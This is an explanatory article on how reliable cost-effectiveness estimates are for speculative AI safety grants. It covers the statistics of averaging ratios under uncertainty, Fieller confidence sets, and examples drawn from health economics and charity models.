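# How reliable are value-per-dollar estimates for speculative AI safety work?

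## What a value-per-dollar estimate is made of

The value per dollar of a charitable project is the good it does divided by what it costs. Economists call the calculation of this ratio cost-effectiveness analysis, and governments and charities use it to choose among programs that pursue the same end. In *Comparative Cost-Effectiveness Analysis to Inform Policy in Developing Countries*, Dhaliwal, Duflo and colleagues (2012) explain that the ratio appeals to policymakers because it sums up a complicated program in one number and lets them compare programs from different countries and years. They compared eleven programs in six countries that aimed to keep children in school. Researchers had tested all eleven in randomized trials, which compare people chosen by lot to receive a program with people who were not chosen.

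Some funders and donors apply the same arithmetic to AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. They usually have in mind an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Trials cannot settle how much a project lowers that risk because, as the forecaster NunoSempere (2026) points out in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, nobody can start several copies of the world and try a different strategy in each. An estimate for AI safety therefore combines a few quantities that people can count with several that they have to guess, sometimes only to within a factor of ten or a hundred. The estimate's reliability depends on those guesses and on how the arithmetic handles their uncertainty.

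### Units of effect

Health economists mostly measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises Britain's National Health Service on which treatments to fund, defines one QALY in its *Glossary* as a year of life in perfect health. A year in worse health counts as a fraction of a QALY. *Quality-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) in healthcare decision making* (Assefa, Feng and Mihaylova, 2026), a briefing for the British Parliament's science office, POST, gives the example of a hypothetical patient. Without treatment, the patient will live three more years with a quality-of-life score of 0.61, which comes to 1.83 QALYs. With treatment, the patient will live five more years with a score of 0.97, or 4.85 QALYs, so the gain is 3.02 QALYs.

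The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures lost health, so a treatment averts DALYs but gains QALYs. In WHO's *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024), one DALY is the loss of one year of full health, and a disease's total is the years lost to early death plus the years of healthy life lost to disability. DALYs and QALYs use different scoring systems, so an analyst cannot simply swap one for the other.

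The common unit for existential risk is the basis point, one hundredth of a percentage point of probability. A project that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.99% averts one basis point. With about eight billion people alive, one basis point of extinction risk corresponds to 800,000 deaths on average, not counting future generations. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses a finer unit, the microdoom, which is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, or a hundredth of a basis point. In one of its deliberately simple models, an additional person in the field averts 49 microdooms, or about half a basis point.

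### Best guesses and the spread around them

A point estimate is a single number given as the best guess of a quantity, without a range. In medicine, it normally comes from data. The HTA Glossary, a reference work on health technology assessment, describes it as a value that researchers obtain from a sample and take as the best estimate for the whole population. Most estimates of AI risk aren't based on a sample, but a reader can't tell from the number "2 basis points" whether it came from a thousand observations or a few hours of thought.

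Unlike a point estimate, a probability distribution shows the values a quantity might take and how likely each one is. Either the expected value or the median can serve as its middle. The expected value, or mean, is the sum of the possible values, each multiplied by its probability. The median is the value that the quantity is equally likely to fall above or below. Suppose a project has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Its expected value is 100 lives and its median is zero. Both are reasonable descriptions, but a funder who wants to do the most good over many grants needs the expected value, because that is what the grants will average if the probabilities are right.

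A "best guess" can mean either the mean or the median, and people do not always know which they have in mind. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) gives this as one reason for its researchers to write down ranges, because doing so would make them ask whether their best guess is really a mean. The distinction hardly matters for a quantity such as adult height, but it matters a great deal for quantities that might be ten times larger than anyone's central guess, since a small chance of a very large value raises the mean without changing the median.

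The standard deviation is roughly how far individual values typically lie from their mean. The standard error is roughly how much an estimated mean would typically vary between samples of the same size. In an example from *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025), 36 people have a mean blood sugar of 106 milligrams per decilitre, with a standard deviation of 30. Dividing 30 by the square root of 36 gives a standard error of 5. With 3,600 people, the standard error would fall to about 0.5, but the standard deviation would stay near 30 because people would still differ from each other as much.

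The coefficient of variation measures spread relative to size by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. In *The implication of the coefficient of centrality for assessing the meaning of the mean*, Trafimow (2014) describes two hypothetical school classes whose exam marks both have a standard deviation of 5 points. One class averages 25 points and the other 75, so their coefficients of variation are 0.200 and 0.067. For guesses that span orders of magnitude, the coefficient can easily exceed 1.

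Analysts can compute these measures as easily for a guessed distribution as for a measured one. Health economists do something similar in what NICE calls probabilistic sensitivity analysis. They assign a distribution to each uncertain input and run the model with values drawn from those distributions, often by computer simulation. The output shows how the stated uncertainties combine, but not whether the analysts stated them correctly. An analyst who guesses an input also can't narrow its range by collecting a larger sample.

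### The chain of factors in an AI safety estimate

Most estimates for AI safety work multiply a handful of factors and divide by a cost:

value per dollar = (probability of catastrophe × share of it that the work removes × share that would not have happened anyway × what is at stake) ÷ cost

GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, similarly multiplies the burden of a disease by the effect of a program and divides by the cost. In an invented AI example, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a research program would remove 0.5% of that chance, and 40% of that reduction would not have happened without the program. The program then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.10 × 0.005 × 0.40 = 0.0002, or 2 basis points. If it costs $4 million, it averts half a basis point per million dollars.

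Because the estimate is a product, an error in any factor changes the result by the same proportion. If each of the three probabilities and shares is three times too high, the product is 27 times too high. Independent errors will partly cancel, so if each factor is typically off by a factor of three, the product is typically off by a factor of about seven. But the errors may well be correlated, since someone who overestimates the risk from AI may also overestimate how much research can reduce it.

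The probability of catastrophe is a judgment, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to compute a frequency. Expert surveys and commissioned forecasts provide a record of what other people believe. NunoSempere puts existential risk from all causes at 7% to 30% over roughly the next century, and labels the range subjective.

The share of the risk that the work removes is also a judgment, and usually the least reliable input. NunoSempere estimates it by guessing how much the whole AI safety community has reduced existential risk, then dividing by the size of that community. The guess for the whole community runs from 0.01% to 2%, a two-hundredfold range, on the reasoning that the reduction is surely not negligible and 5% seems too much. The other inputs to the calculation are 300 to 10,000 people, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year each, over an average of three to seven years. A patient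 researcher could narrow those ranges by counting, but would still have to decide who belongs to the field. The upper figure of 10,000 allows for people whose research helps AI safety without going by that name.

This share can also be negative. NunoSempere notes that the community around AI safety played a part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that less scrupulous actors may have learned from talk of AI's dangers how powerful the technology could become. The estimate of 0.01% to 2% includes only positive effects, on the view that technical research is relatively harmless. A funder who disagrees would need a distribution that extends below zero.

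The share that would not have happened anyway, which economists call the counterfactual share, accounts for the possibility that another donor would have paid for the project or an equally good researcher would have taken the job. Estimating it also relies mostly on judgment, though records of how many qualified applicants a program turns away, or of which other funders considered a grant, can help.

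A related mistake is to assume that the next person or dollar will contribute as much as the average one. Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) divided a 10% chance that the field averts disaster, in the scenarios where its work matters, by the expected number of people in the field. A commenter objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance of 1,000. If so, each new person adds less than the average, and the calculation overstates what an extra person or dollar achieves. The diminishing-returns model in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* is meant to account for this, and its estimate depends heavily on how many people already work in the field.

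The value of what is at stake depends on how many people are alive, which demographers can estimate, and on how much weight future people deserve, an ethical question whose answers differ by many orders of magnitude. Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, sets future generations aside and starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones adds that the case for large spending also depends on how effective the spending is, meaning what share of the risk it removes. Donors who only want to rank AI safety projects against each other can often leave out the stakes, because the same factor multiplies the value of any two projects that would avert the same catastrophe. They can compare basis points of risk removed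 per million dollars instead, but they need to include the stakes when comparing AI safety with other causes, such as malaria nets.

Cost is the part of the estimate that comes closest to being measurable, because a grant has a stated size. But J-PAL's *Conducting cost-effectiveness analysis (CEA)*, a guide from a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programs, warns that cost data are scarce even for programs whose effects have been carefully evaluated. It adds that reconstructing costs afterwards is harder and less accurate than recording them along the way. For an AI safety project, the cost may also include other useful work the researchers could have done, or later grants that the first one commits a funder to make.

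The 2026 post *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* uses nearly the same inputs: AI risk, tractability (how far the work can reduce that risk), replaceability and the population at stake. It too warns that the results are very sensitive to parameters nobody knows.

### Value per dollar and cost per unit

The same result can be expressed as value per dollar (effect divided by cost, where higher is better) or as cost per unit (cost divided by effect, where lower is better). J-PAL's guide uses both forms, giving dollars per extra day of attendance and extra years of schooling per $100 as examples. According to J-PAL's *Infinitely cost-effective?*, mass deworming in Kenyan schools bought 11.91 additional years of schooling per $100, or about $8.40 per additional year.

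Health agencies generally prefer cost per unit. Their standard measure is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), which is a treatment's extra cost over its alternative divided by its extra health effect. If treating POST's hypothetical patient cost £90,600 more than doing nothing, the ICER would be £90,600 ÷ 3.02, or £30,000 per QALY. Since April 2026, NICE has used a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY to judge whether a treatment is good value. Writers on existential risk use both forms. NunoSempere's median for technical AI safety research is $26.7 million per basis point or, inverted, 0.0374 basis points per million dollars.

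When a project's effect is a single fixed number, the choice between value per dollar and cost per basis point is a matter of taste. The choice matters when the effect is uncertain, because cost per basis point puts the uncertain quantity in the denominator. Suppose a $1 million project averts between 0.001 and 1 basis point. Its value per dollar ranges from 0.001 to 1 basis point per million dollars, and the poor outcomes are close together near zero. Its cost per basis point ranges from $1 million to $1 billion, and the poor outcomes are spread widely across the high end. If the project might achieve nothing, its cost per basis point in that case is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero.

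Costs can cause the same kind of problem. J-PAL describes a Kenyan program that hired contract teachers, who are often paid a fraction of a civil servant's salary. The program would save money if these teachers replaced civil-service teachers, so J-PAL set its cost to zero, and its learning gain per $100 came out as infinite. AI safety grants rarely cost nothing, but many may have effects close to zero, so cost per unit is the riskier measure for this field.

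### A $10 million grant

In a simple invented example, a funder considers a $10 million grant for a research program. The program has a 10% chance of succeeding and averting 10 basis points of existential risk, and a 90% chance of mostly failing and averting 0.01 basis points. The funder knows the cost exactly, and the example assumes that the probabilities are right, which no real funder could be sure of.

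The expected effect is 0.10 × 10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 1.009 basis points. The unlikely success contributes 1 basis point of this, and the failures contribute only 0.009. The median effect is 0.01 basis points, about a hundredth of the mean. The standard deviation is about 3 basis points, so the coefficient of variation is also about 3. No single grant can have an effect equal to the mean, but a funder who made a great many independent grants of this kind would average close to it.

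The funder divides to turn that effect into a ratio, and three errors can enter at or after that step. First, the funder may average the ratio over the possible outcomes, but the ratio of the averages is the one that correctly relates the money spent to the risk averted. Second, an analyst may give a finite interval for the cost per unit when the evidence cannot rule out an effect of zero, which means the cost has no upper limit. Third, a funder who picks the highest of many noisy estimates will tend to pick one that is too high.

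## Why the average of a ratio misleads

An average of ratios can mislead for two reasons. Researchers who measure two quantities in a limited sample and divide one by the other introduce sampling bias, which shrinks as they collect more data. Analysts who run a model many times and average the ratio from every run are calculating the wrong summary, so more runs don't help. AI safety estimates suffer mainly from the second problem, since few of their inputs come from samples.

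Both faults come from the same arithmetic. If X is positive and uncertain, the average of 1/X is larger than 1 divided by the average of X. Suppose X is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Its average is 1.5, and 1 ÷ 1.5 is 0.667, but the average of 1/1 and 1/2 is 0.75. Ogliore, Huss and Nagashima (2011) prove the general rule in *Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis* by multiplying the average of X by the average of 1/X. The product contains pairs such as 2/1 + 1/2. A positive number plus its reciprocal is more than 2 unless the number is 1, so the product is greater than 1.

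### Bias in a ratio computed from a sample

The size of the bias follows from a short derivation. Call the numerator Y and the denominator X, with means μY and μX. Write each as its mean adjusted by a relative error, so that Y = μY(1 + v) and X = μX(1 + u), where u and v both average zero. Then

Y/X = (μY/μX) × (1 + v)/(1 + u)

When u is small, 1/(1 + u) is close to 1 − u + u². Multiplying out and dropping the smallest terms leaves

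Y/X ≈ (μY/μX) × (1 + v − u − uv + u²)

Now take the average. The terms u and v disappear. The average of u² is the square of X's coefficient of variation, CVx², and the average of uv is ρ·CVx·CVy, where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. With E standing for expected value, the result is

E[Y/X] ≈ (μY/μX) × (1 + CVx² − ρ·CVx·CVy)

Uncertainty in the denominator raises the average ratio, while uncertainty in the numerator has no effect by itself. A positive correlation between the two brings the average back down, because large denominators then tend to come with large numerators. If the two are independent, a coefficient of variation of 0.1 in the denominator produces an upward bias of about 1%, and one of 0.5 produces about 25%.

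If researchers average each quantity over n observations before dividing, they can replace X and Y in this formula with the sample means. The coefficient of variation of a sample mean is proportional to 1/√n, and each bias term multiplies two such coefficients, so the bias is proportional to 1/n. Stinnett (1996), in *Adjusting for bias in C/E ratio estimates*, notes that the bias in the usual estimate of a treatment's cost-effectiveness ratio may be negligible in a large study but can matter in a small one. For small studies, Stinnett uses the bootstrap, which resamples the patients' data many times to estimate the bias and then corrects for it.

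Taking more measurements does not reduce the bias if researchers calculate a ratio for each one and then average the ratios. Ogliore and colleagues describe this problem in mass spectrometers, which count the atoms of different isotopes over many short cycles. Laboratories traditionally calculated a ratio for each cycle and averaged the ratios. With 20 atoms per cycle in the denominator, that average is about 5% too high, whether the machine runs for ten cycles or a thousand. Adding up each isotope's counts and dividing the totals reduces the bias to about 0.05% after 100 cycles.

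The difference was enough to produce a false discovery. Huss and a colleague had earlier reported traces of iron-60 in grains from the Krymka meteorite, which would have been evidence of a nearby stellar source such as a supernova. When Ogliore and colleagues recalculated the ratios from total counts, they could no longer distinguish the signal from zero. Telus, Huss and colleagues (2012) then reanalyzed a range of published data sets in *Recalculation of data for short-lived radionuclide systems using less-biased ratio estimation*. Some of the reported findings disappeared, while others hardly changed.

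### Ratios that have no average

The approximation above works only if the denominator stays well away from zero. *Graphon Mixtures* (2025), a paper on models of networks, states the approximation for any denominator that has zero probability of being exactly 0. That condition is too weak to guarantee that the ratio has an average. A denominator that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) meets it, but the ratio still has no average.

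When X follows a bell curve, the average of 1/X is undefined because of the values of X near zero. We can divide the values just above zero into bands of 0.01 to 0.1, 0.001 to 0.01, and so on. Each band is a tenth as wide as the one before, so X is about a tenth as likely to fall in it, but 1/X is ten times larger there. Every band therefore adds about the same amount to the average, and there are infinitely many bands, so their total is infinite. The curve also extends below zero, where the total is negative infinity for the same reason, and the two infinities have no defined sum.

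Daly, Hess and Train (2012), in *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models*, prove that the average of 1/X exists only if the probability density of X falls to zero fast enough as X approaches zero. The normal distribution does not meet this condition, and neither does a normal distribution cut off at zero or a uniform distribution that starts at zero. The lognormal distribution, a skewed distribution often used for quantities that span orders of magnitude, meets it.

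Averaging more observations doesn't help when a ratio has no mean. If the numerator and denominator are independent, normal and centred on zero, their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that the average of any number of independent Cauchy values has the same distribution as a single value, so the average of a thousand is no more informative than one. Wakker and Klaassen (1995) raised this problem for cost-effectiveness ratios in medicine, and they advise against basing a decision on the ratio when the data don't clearly distinguish the effect from zero.

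Computer simulations can hide the problem, because a computer will always return an average of the values it has drawn, even when the true mean doesn't exist. Daly and colleagues showed this with a model of what travellers will pay to save time, in which the denominator is uncertain. They ran each simulation ten times, drawing ten million values each time. With a triangular denominator, for which the mean exists, the ten runs averaged 8.32 with a standard deviation of 0.01. With a normal denominator, for which it doesn't, they averaged 1.88 with a standard deviation of 6.57. An analyst who ran the normal version only once might have got a plausible answer and had no reason to doubt it.

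Large samples make the problem less serious in practice. Franz notes that the denominator's coefficient of variation falls as the sample grows, and once the denominator is many standard errors from zero, researchers can treat the ratio as if it had a mean. Analysts who guess the effect of an AI safety project can't use this remedy.

### The average a funder needs

The $10 million grant from the previous section has a 10% chance of averting 10 basis points and a 90% chance of averting 0.01. Every average exists because there are only two possible outcomes, both with positive effects. The ratio of means is the cost divided by the expected effect, which is $10 million ÷ 1.009, or about $9.9 million per basis point.

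The mean of ratios is the average of the cost per basis point in each case, weighted by probability. Success costs $1 million per basis point and failure costs $1 billion, so the mean is 0.10 × $1 million + 0.90 × $1,000 million, or about $900 million per basis point. The grant now looks 91 times more expensive, although its probabilities are the same.

A funder who made 100 independent grants of this kind would spend $1 billion and expect to avert about 101 basis points, at $9.9 million per basis point. Almost all of the benefit would come from the 10% of the money that went to successful grants.

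The mean of ratios weights each outcome's cost per basis point by the outcome's probability alone, so failure gets 90% of the weight. To match what the funder's money buys, each outcome's probability must also be multiplied by the number of basis points it averts. Failure then gets about 0.9% of the weight, which is its share of the expected benefit.

In *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, Stinnett and Paltiel (1997) chose the ratio of means for health economics. They show that it follows directly from the theory behind cost-effectiveness analysis, while the mean of ratios is internally inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices. The $10 million grant illustrates both problems. Its average value per dollar is 0.1009 basis points per million dollars, which inverts to $9.9 million per basis point, but its average cost per basis point is $900 million, 91 times as much.

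Comparing average costs per basis point can lead a funder to make an inefficient choice. Suppose a rival $10 million grant would avert 0.1 basis points with certainty, at a cost of $100 million per basis point. The funder would prefer it to the original grant, which averages $900 million per basis point, even though the original has ten times the expected effect.

The mean of ratios also depends heavily on how small an effect is assumed for failure. If failure averted 0.001 basis points instead of 0.01, the average cost per basis point would rise from $900 million to $9 billion, while the cost divided by the expected effect would barely move, from $9.91 million to $9.99 million. Nobody can tell 0.01 basis points from 0.001 in practice, so an average that depends on the difference is of little use.

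Health economists now generally average costs and benefits separately before dividing one by the other. *Evaluation of the Cost-effectiveness of Infection Control Strategies to Reduce Hospital-Onset Clostridioides* describes a hospital model that calculates its main ratios from mean costs and mean QALYs across all runs. The model uses the ratios from individual runs only to count how many fall below a given price per QALY, which is safe because a few enormous values don't distort a count.

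Bang and Zhao (2026), in *Meta‐Analysis of Cost‐Effectiveness*, take the same approach to combining published studies. They pool 16 studies of wound care and find that the treatments save $1,973 per patient and add 0.21 years of benefit on average, a ratio of −$9,332 per year. A plain average of the studies' own ratios would be about +$40,000 per year, which makes treatments that save money look as if they cost money. The sign changes because of one study, in which treatment cost an extra $183 and added 0.0002 QALYs, or $915,000 per QALY. Bang and Zhao offer the example as a statistical exercise, since the studies measured benefit in different ways, but it shows how far one near-zero denominator can move an average.

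### How the gap grows with uncertainty

Analysts who guess a range such as "0.01 to 1 basis point" often turn it into a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. If the logarithm of X has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then E[X] = exp(μ + σ²/2). The logarithm of 1/X has mean −μ and the same standard deviation, so E[1/X] = exp(−μ + σ²/2). Multiplying the two cancels μ:

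E[X] × E[1/X] = exp(σ²)

For a fixed cost, this product is the factor by which the mean of ratios exceeds the ratio of means. It depends only on the width of the range. On the logarithmic scale, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle, which gives the following factors.

| Top of 90% range ÷ bottom | σ | Mean of ratios ÷ ratio of means |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.40 | about 7 |
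| 1,000 | 2.10 | about 82 |
| 10,000 | 2.80 | about 2,500 |

Suppose a $10 million project has an effect with a 90% range of 0.01 to 1 basis point, a median of 0.1 and a mean of about 0.27. Dividing the cost by the mean effect gives $38 million per basis point, dividing by the median gives $100 million, and averaging the ratio of cost to effect gives $266 million. An analyst could defend any of the three as a "best guess" of the cost per basis point, but only $38 million matches what a funder can expect from a large budget.

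Medians at least stay consistent when a ratio is inverted, so a median of $100 million per basis point is also a median of 0.01 basis points per million dollars. But they leave out rare large successes, so the median cost of the two-outcome grant is $1 billion per basis point, even further from $9.9 million than the mean of ratios is.

The second-order approximation is exact for a lognormal denominator and a fixed numerator, because 1 + CVx² equals exp(σ²). For the two-outcome grant, however, it gives a gap of about 10 when the true gap is 91. When effects are very uncertain, analysts should therefore calculate the two averages directly instead of relying on the formula.

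### The same mistake in charity models

Buonanno's *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* found that several models built to compare charities used the mean of ratios. Its simplest example is an imaginary program that costs $10,000 and is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. The program saves 100 lives on average, at $100 each. But dividing cost by effect in Guesstimate, an online spreadsheet that runs simulations on uncertain inputs, gives a mean of $3,400 per life. Almost all of that comes from the case in which the program spends $10,000 to save one life.

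Checking the range as well as the mean does not always reveal the mistake. In another of Buonanno's examples, a program has a 4.8% chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise saves one. The 5th and 95th percentiles are both one life, so the usual 90% range misses the outcome that accounts for nearly all the expected benefit. Many AI safety projects similarly have a small chance of mattering a great deal.

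The size of the error varies across the three real models that Buonanno lists. In a review of a large foundation's grants for criminal justice reform, correcting it changed a result by an order of magnitude. The two methods gave 54 and 31 in the second model, and 19 and 12 in the third. Buonanno guessed in the comments that about a third of Guesstimate models contain some version of the problem, but had not counted them.

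*1/E(X) is not E(1/X)*, by EdoArad, explains the mathematics, including the lognormal case. In one of its examples, the cost is fixed and the effect is equally likely to be 1 or 10 QALYs. If the cost is $10, dividing it by the expected effect of 5.5 QALYs gives $1.82 per QALY, while averaging the two possible ratios, $10 and $1 per QALY, gives $5.50.

A commenter on Buonanno's post asked whether the answer changes when the uncertainty is about the program itself, which might always save one life, always save 100, or always save 199. Repeating the program would then never average out the uncertainty, and the commenter concluded that the expected cost stays at $3,400 per life. The average of the ratio does stay at $3,400, but a donor still expects to save 100 lives with the first $10,000, and would save fewer on average by choosing a program that saves ten lives for certain.

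Many AI safety projects share the same unknowns, above all the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is much lower than a funder thinks, every grant in the portfolio is worth less, and the funder's actual cost per basis point may be far from the estimate. The ratio of means is still the right guide for a funder who wants the largest expected reduction in risk. A funder who also wants protection against the whole portfolio failing needs to look at the spread of total effects, which neither the ratio of means nor the mean of the ratios describes.

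### When the cost is uncertain too

The simplest way to avoid the mistake is to divide effect by cost rather than cost by effect. If a funder will spend exactly $10 million, the average of the ratios equals the average effect divided by $10 million, and an effect of zero gives a ratio of zero instead of an undefined one. Several commenters on Buonanno's post recommended averaging value per dollar for this reason.

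The two calculations again give different answers when the cost is uncertain. Buonanno at first recommended dividing mean cost by mean effect, but changed position in 2023 after commenters objected. The revised post describes a program that is certain to save one life, at a cost of $10, $1,000 or $1,990 with equal probability. A donor who promises to pay whatever the program costs will pay $1,000 per life on average. If the program can be repeated at the same unknown price, a donor who gives a fixed $6,000 will save 600, 6 or about 3 lives. The average is 203 lives, or about $30 per life.

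In a comment on EdoArad's post, Michael St Jules suggested reconciling these answers by comparing the expected effect of the money with the amount the donor expects to spend. The first donor expects to spend $1,000 and save one life, while the second will spend $6,000 and expects to save 203 lives. Both answers are ratios of means, and they differ because the donors are buying different things.

Research is usually closer to the first case. A bednet charity that finds nets at half the price can buy twice as many, but a research team that solves its problem for a tenth of the budget can't get ten times the value by spending the rest on the same problem. If the leftover money goes back to the funder, the estimate should count only what the team spent as the cost.

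Suppose the funder of the $10 million grant has promised to fund the program to completion, and the final cost is equally likely to be $5 million or $15 million, whether or not the research succeeds. The ratio of means is still 1.009 ÷ 10, or about 0.10 basis points per million dollars. Averaging the value per dollar gives about 0.13, which is a third too high because it gives too much weight to the outcomes where the program costs $5 million.

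Averaging the ratio can also understate value per dollar. Funders often renew grants that are going well and drop those that are not. If a success ends up costing $55 million and a failure $5 million, the expected cost is still $10 million and the ratio of means is still about 0.10. But the average of the ratio falls to 0.02, a fifth of the right answer, because the successes are now the expensive outcomes.

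St Jules points out that averaging value per dollar can even make a harmful project look good. For example, a policy campaign might have a 10% chance of costing $1 million and averting 1 basis point of risk, and a 90% chance of costing $100 million and adding 0.2 basis points through a backlash. On average the campaign raises the risk by 0.08 basis points, but its average value per dollar is positive. It averages about 0.1 basis points averted per million dollars, nearly the same as the $10 million grant.

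## Confidence intervals for a ratio

A ratio of means estimated from a sample has sampling error. Analysts usually report the ratio with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The share of samples in which the range captures the true value is the method's coverage. For an ordinary mean, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. A ratio needs a different method because the cost per unit has no upper limit if the effect may be zero.

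### Fieller's method

In 1940, the statistician E. C. Fieller published a method for calculating confidence intervals for ratios in a paper on standardizing insulin. Drug researchers and health economists still use it. *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* (Liu and Chen, 2026) applies it to two trials of implanted heart devices.

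The method avoids dividing the estimated mean cost, y, by the estimated mean effect, x. If ρ is the true ratio, the true cost equals ρ times the true effect, so y − ρx averages zero. Because y − ρx is a difference, it is normally distributed if both estimates are, however close x is to zero.

The next step, as Franz sets out the derivation, is to divide this difference by its standard error. With s_y and s_x for the standard errors of cost and effect, and s_xy for the covariance of their errors, the result is

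T(ρ) = (y − ρx) ÷ √(s_y² − 2ρ·s_xy + ρ²·s_x²)

If samples are large, T calculated at the true ratio falls between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of them. (Small samples need a slightly larger cutoff, from the t-distribution.) An analyst can test any candidate ratio, such as $300,000 per unit, by calculating T and rejecting the candidate if T falls outside those limits. The Fieller set consists of every candidate that is not rejected. The test rejects the true ratio in 5% of samples, so the set contains it in the other 95%.

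Nobody has to test the candidates one by one. Writing q for 1.96, squaring the condition and collecting terms gives a quadratic inequality:

(x² − q²s_x²)ρ² − 2(xy − q²s_xy)ρ + (y² − q²s_y²) ≤ 0

The shape of the confidence set depends on the sign of the coefficient of ρ². The coefficient is positive when the effect is statistically significant, meaning more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The curve then opens upward and is below zero between its two roots, so the set is a bounded interval. If the effect is closer to zero, the curve opens downward. It usually still has two roots, and the set is everything except the gap between them. If it has no roots, every number satisfies the inequality and the set is the whole line. With uncorrelated errors, this happens when (x/s_x)² + (y/s_y)² is less than 1.96², so neither the cost nor the effect can be statistically significant. The set is never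 empty because it always contains the estimate y/x, where T is zero.

### One estimate with two standard errors

Suppose a program costs an estimated $1 million, with a standard error of $0.1 million, and produces an estimated 2 units of benefit. The errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated. The point estimate is $500,000 per unit.

If the effect's standard error is 0.5, the coefficient of ρ² is 4 − 3.84 × 0.25, or about 3.04. The roots are 0.317 and 0.999, so the 95% interval runs from $317,000 to $999,000 per unit. It extends much further above the estimate than below it.

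If the standard error is 1.5, the effect is 1.33 standard errors from zero and the coefficient becomes 4 − 3.84 × 2.25 ≈ −4.64. The roots are now −1.06 and 0.196, so the set contains every cost per unit above $196,000 or below −$1.06 million. The point estimate is still $500,000, so a reader who sees only that figure can't tell the two programs apart.

*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) includes a picture that makes the second answer less strange. Effect is on the horizontal axis and cost is on the vertical axis, with the estimate at (2, 1). The ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. An ellipse around the point extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Two lines from the origin just touch the ellipse, one on either side, and every line from the origin that crosses the ellipse lies in the wedge between them. The slopes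 of the lines in this wedge make up the Fieller set.

With a standard error of 0.5, the ellipse extends from 1.02 to 2.98 units, well to the right of the vertical axis. With a standard error of 1.5, it extends from −0.94 to 4.94 and crosses the axis, so the wedge contains the axis. Lines just to the right of vertical have enormous positive slopes, and lines just to the left have enormous negative slopes. The confidence set therefore has two pieces, one extending to infinity and the other to minus infinity, even though these steep lines are close together. If the ellipse covered the origin, every line through the origin would meet it and the set would include every real number, but that can't happen here because the cost is ten standard errors above zero.

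The picture also gives a short proof that the method covers the true ratio exactly 95% of the time when the estimates are normal. Projecting the plot along the line through the origin whose slope is the true ratio sends the true point and the origin to the same position. The ellipse projects to an ordinary 95% confidence interval for that position. The interval contains the position in 95% of samples, and those are the samples in which the line crosses the ellipse.

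Expressing the ratio as units per $1 million instead of cost per unit removes most of the difficulty. Inverting the two limits gives a bounded interval from about −0.95 to 5.1. It includes zero and negative values, as it should when the effect's own interval does. The program might therefore do nothing or some harm, and it is unlikely to produce more than about five units per $1 million. The set for cost per unit, "above $196,000 or below −$1.06 million", contains the same information, but few people could extract it.

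### The delta method

Analysts who want a tidy interval often use the delta method, which Franz calls the Taylor method. It treats the ratio as roughly a straight-line function of x and y near the estimate, and gives

y/x ± 1.96 × |y/x| × √(s_x²/x² + s_y²/y² − 2s_xy/(xy))

The interval is symmetric around the estimate and always finite. When the denominator is many standard errors from zero, the interval agrees closely with Fieller's. The table compares the two methods for the same program and adds an intermediate standard error.

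| Standard error of effect | Fieller set, per unit | Delta-method interval, per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $317,000 to $999,000 | $236,000 to $764,000 |
| 1.0 | $243,000 to $25 million | about $0 to $1.0 million |
| 1.5 | above $196,000 or below −$1.06 million | −$242,000 to $1.24 million |

In the last row, the delta-method interval is wrong at both ends. It excludes $2 million per unit, although that corresponds to an effect of 0.5 units, only one standard error below the estimate. The interval also includes $0 per unit, when the estimated cost is ten standard errors from zero.

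*Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a paper on uncertainty in health economics, gives an example of a symmetric 95% interval for a ratio. The extra cost is $7,980 and the extra effect is 0.02293, so the ratio is about $348,000 per unit of effect, and the interval extends down to −$372,322. According to the paper, a negative ratio is hard to interpret because it could come from a treatment that saves money or from one that makes patients worse. The negative part of the interval therefore covers opposite conclusions about the treatment.

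### Why an always-finite interval cannot keep its promise

*The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter* (Gleser and Hwang, 1987) proves that, for a class of statistical problems, no formula can give intervals with both a confidence level above zero and a finite expected length. *Infinite Diameter Confidence Sets in Hedges' Publication Bias Model* (Moss, 2019) restates the theorem and applies it to the ratio of two means. If the denominator's true mean could be zero, every valid confidence set for the ratio must sometimes be infinitely long, almost regardless of how the data are distributed.

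Suppose the program above costs $1 million and the standard error of its effect is 1.5. The true effect might be 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 units, which makes the true cost per unit $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion. Samples from these three worlds are practically indistinguishable, because the effects differ by far less than the standard error. A method with 95% coverage must include $10 million in 95% of samples from the first world, $100 million in 95% of samples from the second, and so on for ever smaller effects. It therefore has to include arbitrarily large values nearly every time the effect is close to zero. Moss's version of the proof extends this conclusion to large effects. Any sample that could arise with a tiny effect could also arise with a large one, if less often, so the method must have some chance of returning an infinite set there as well.

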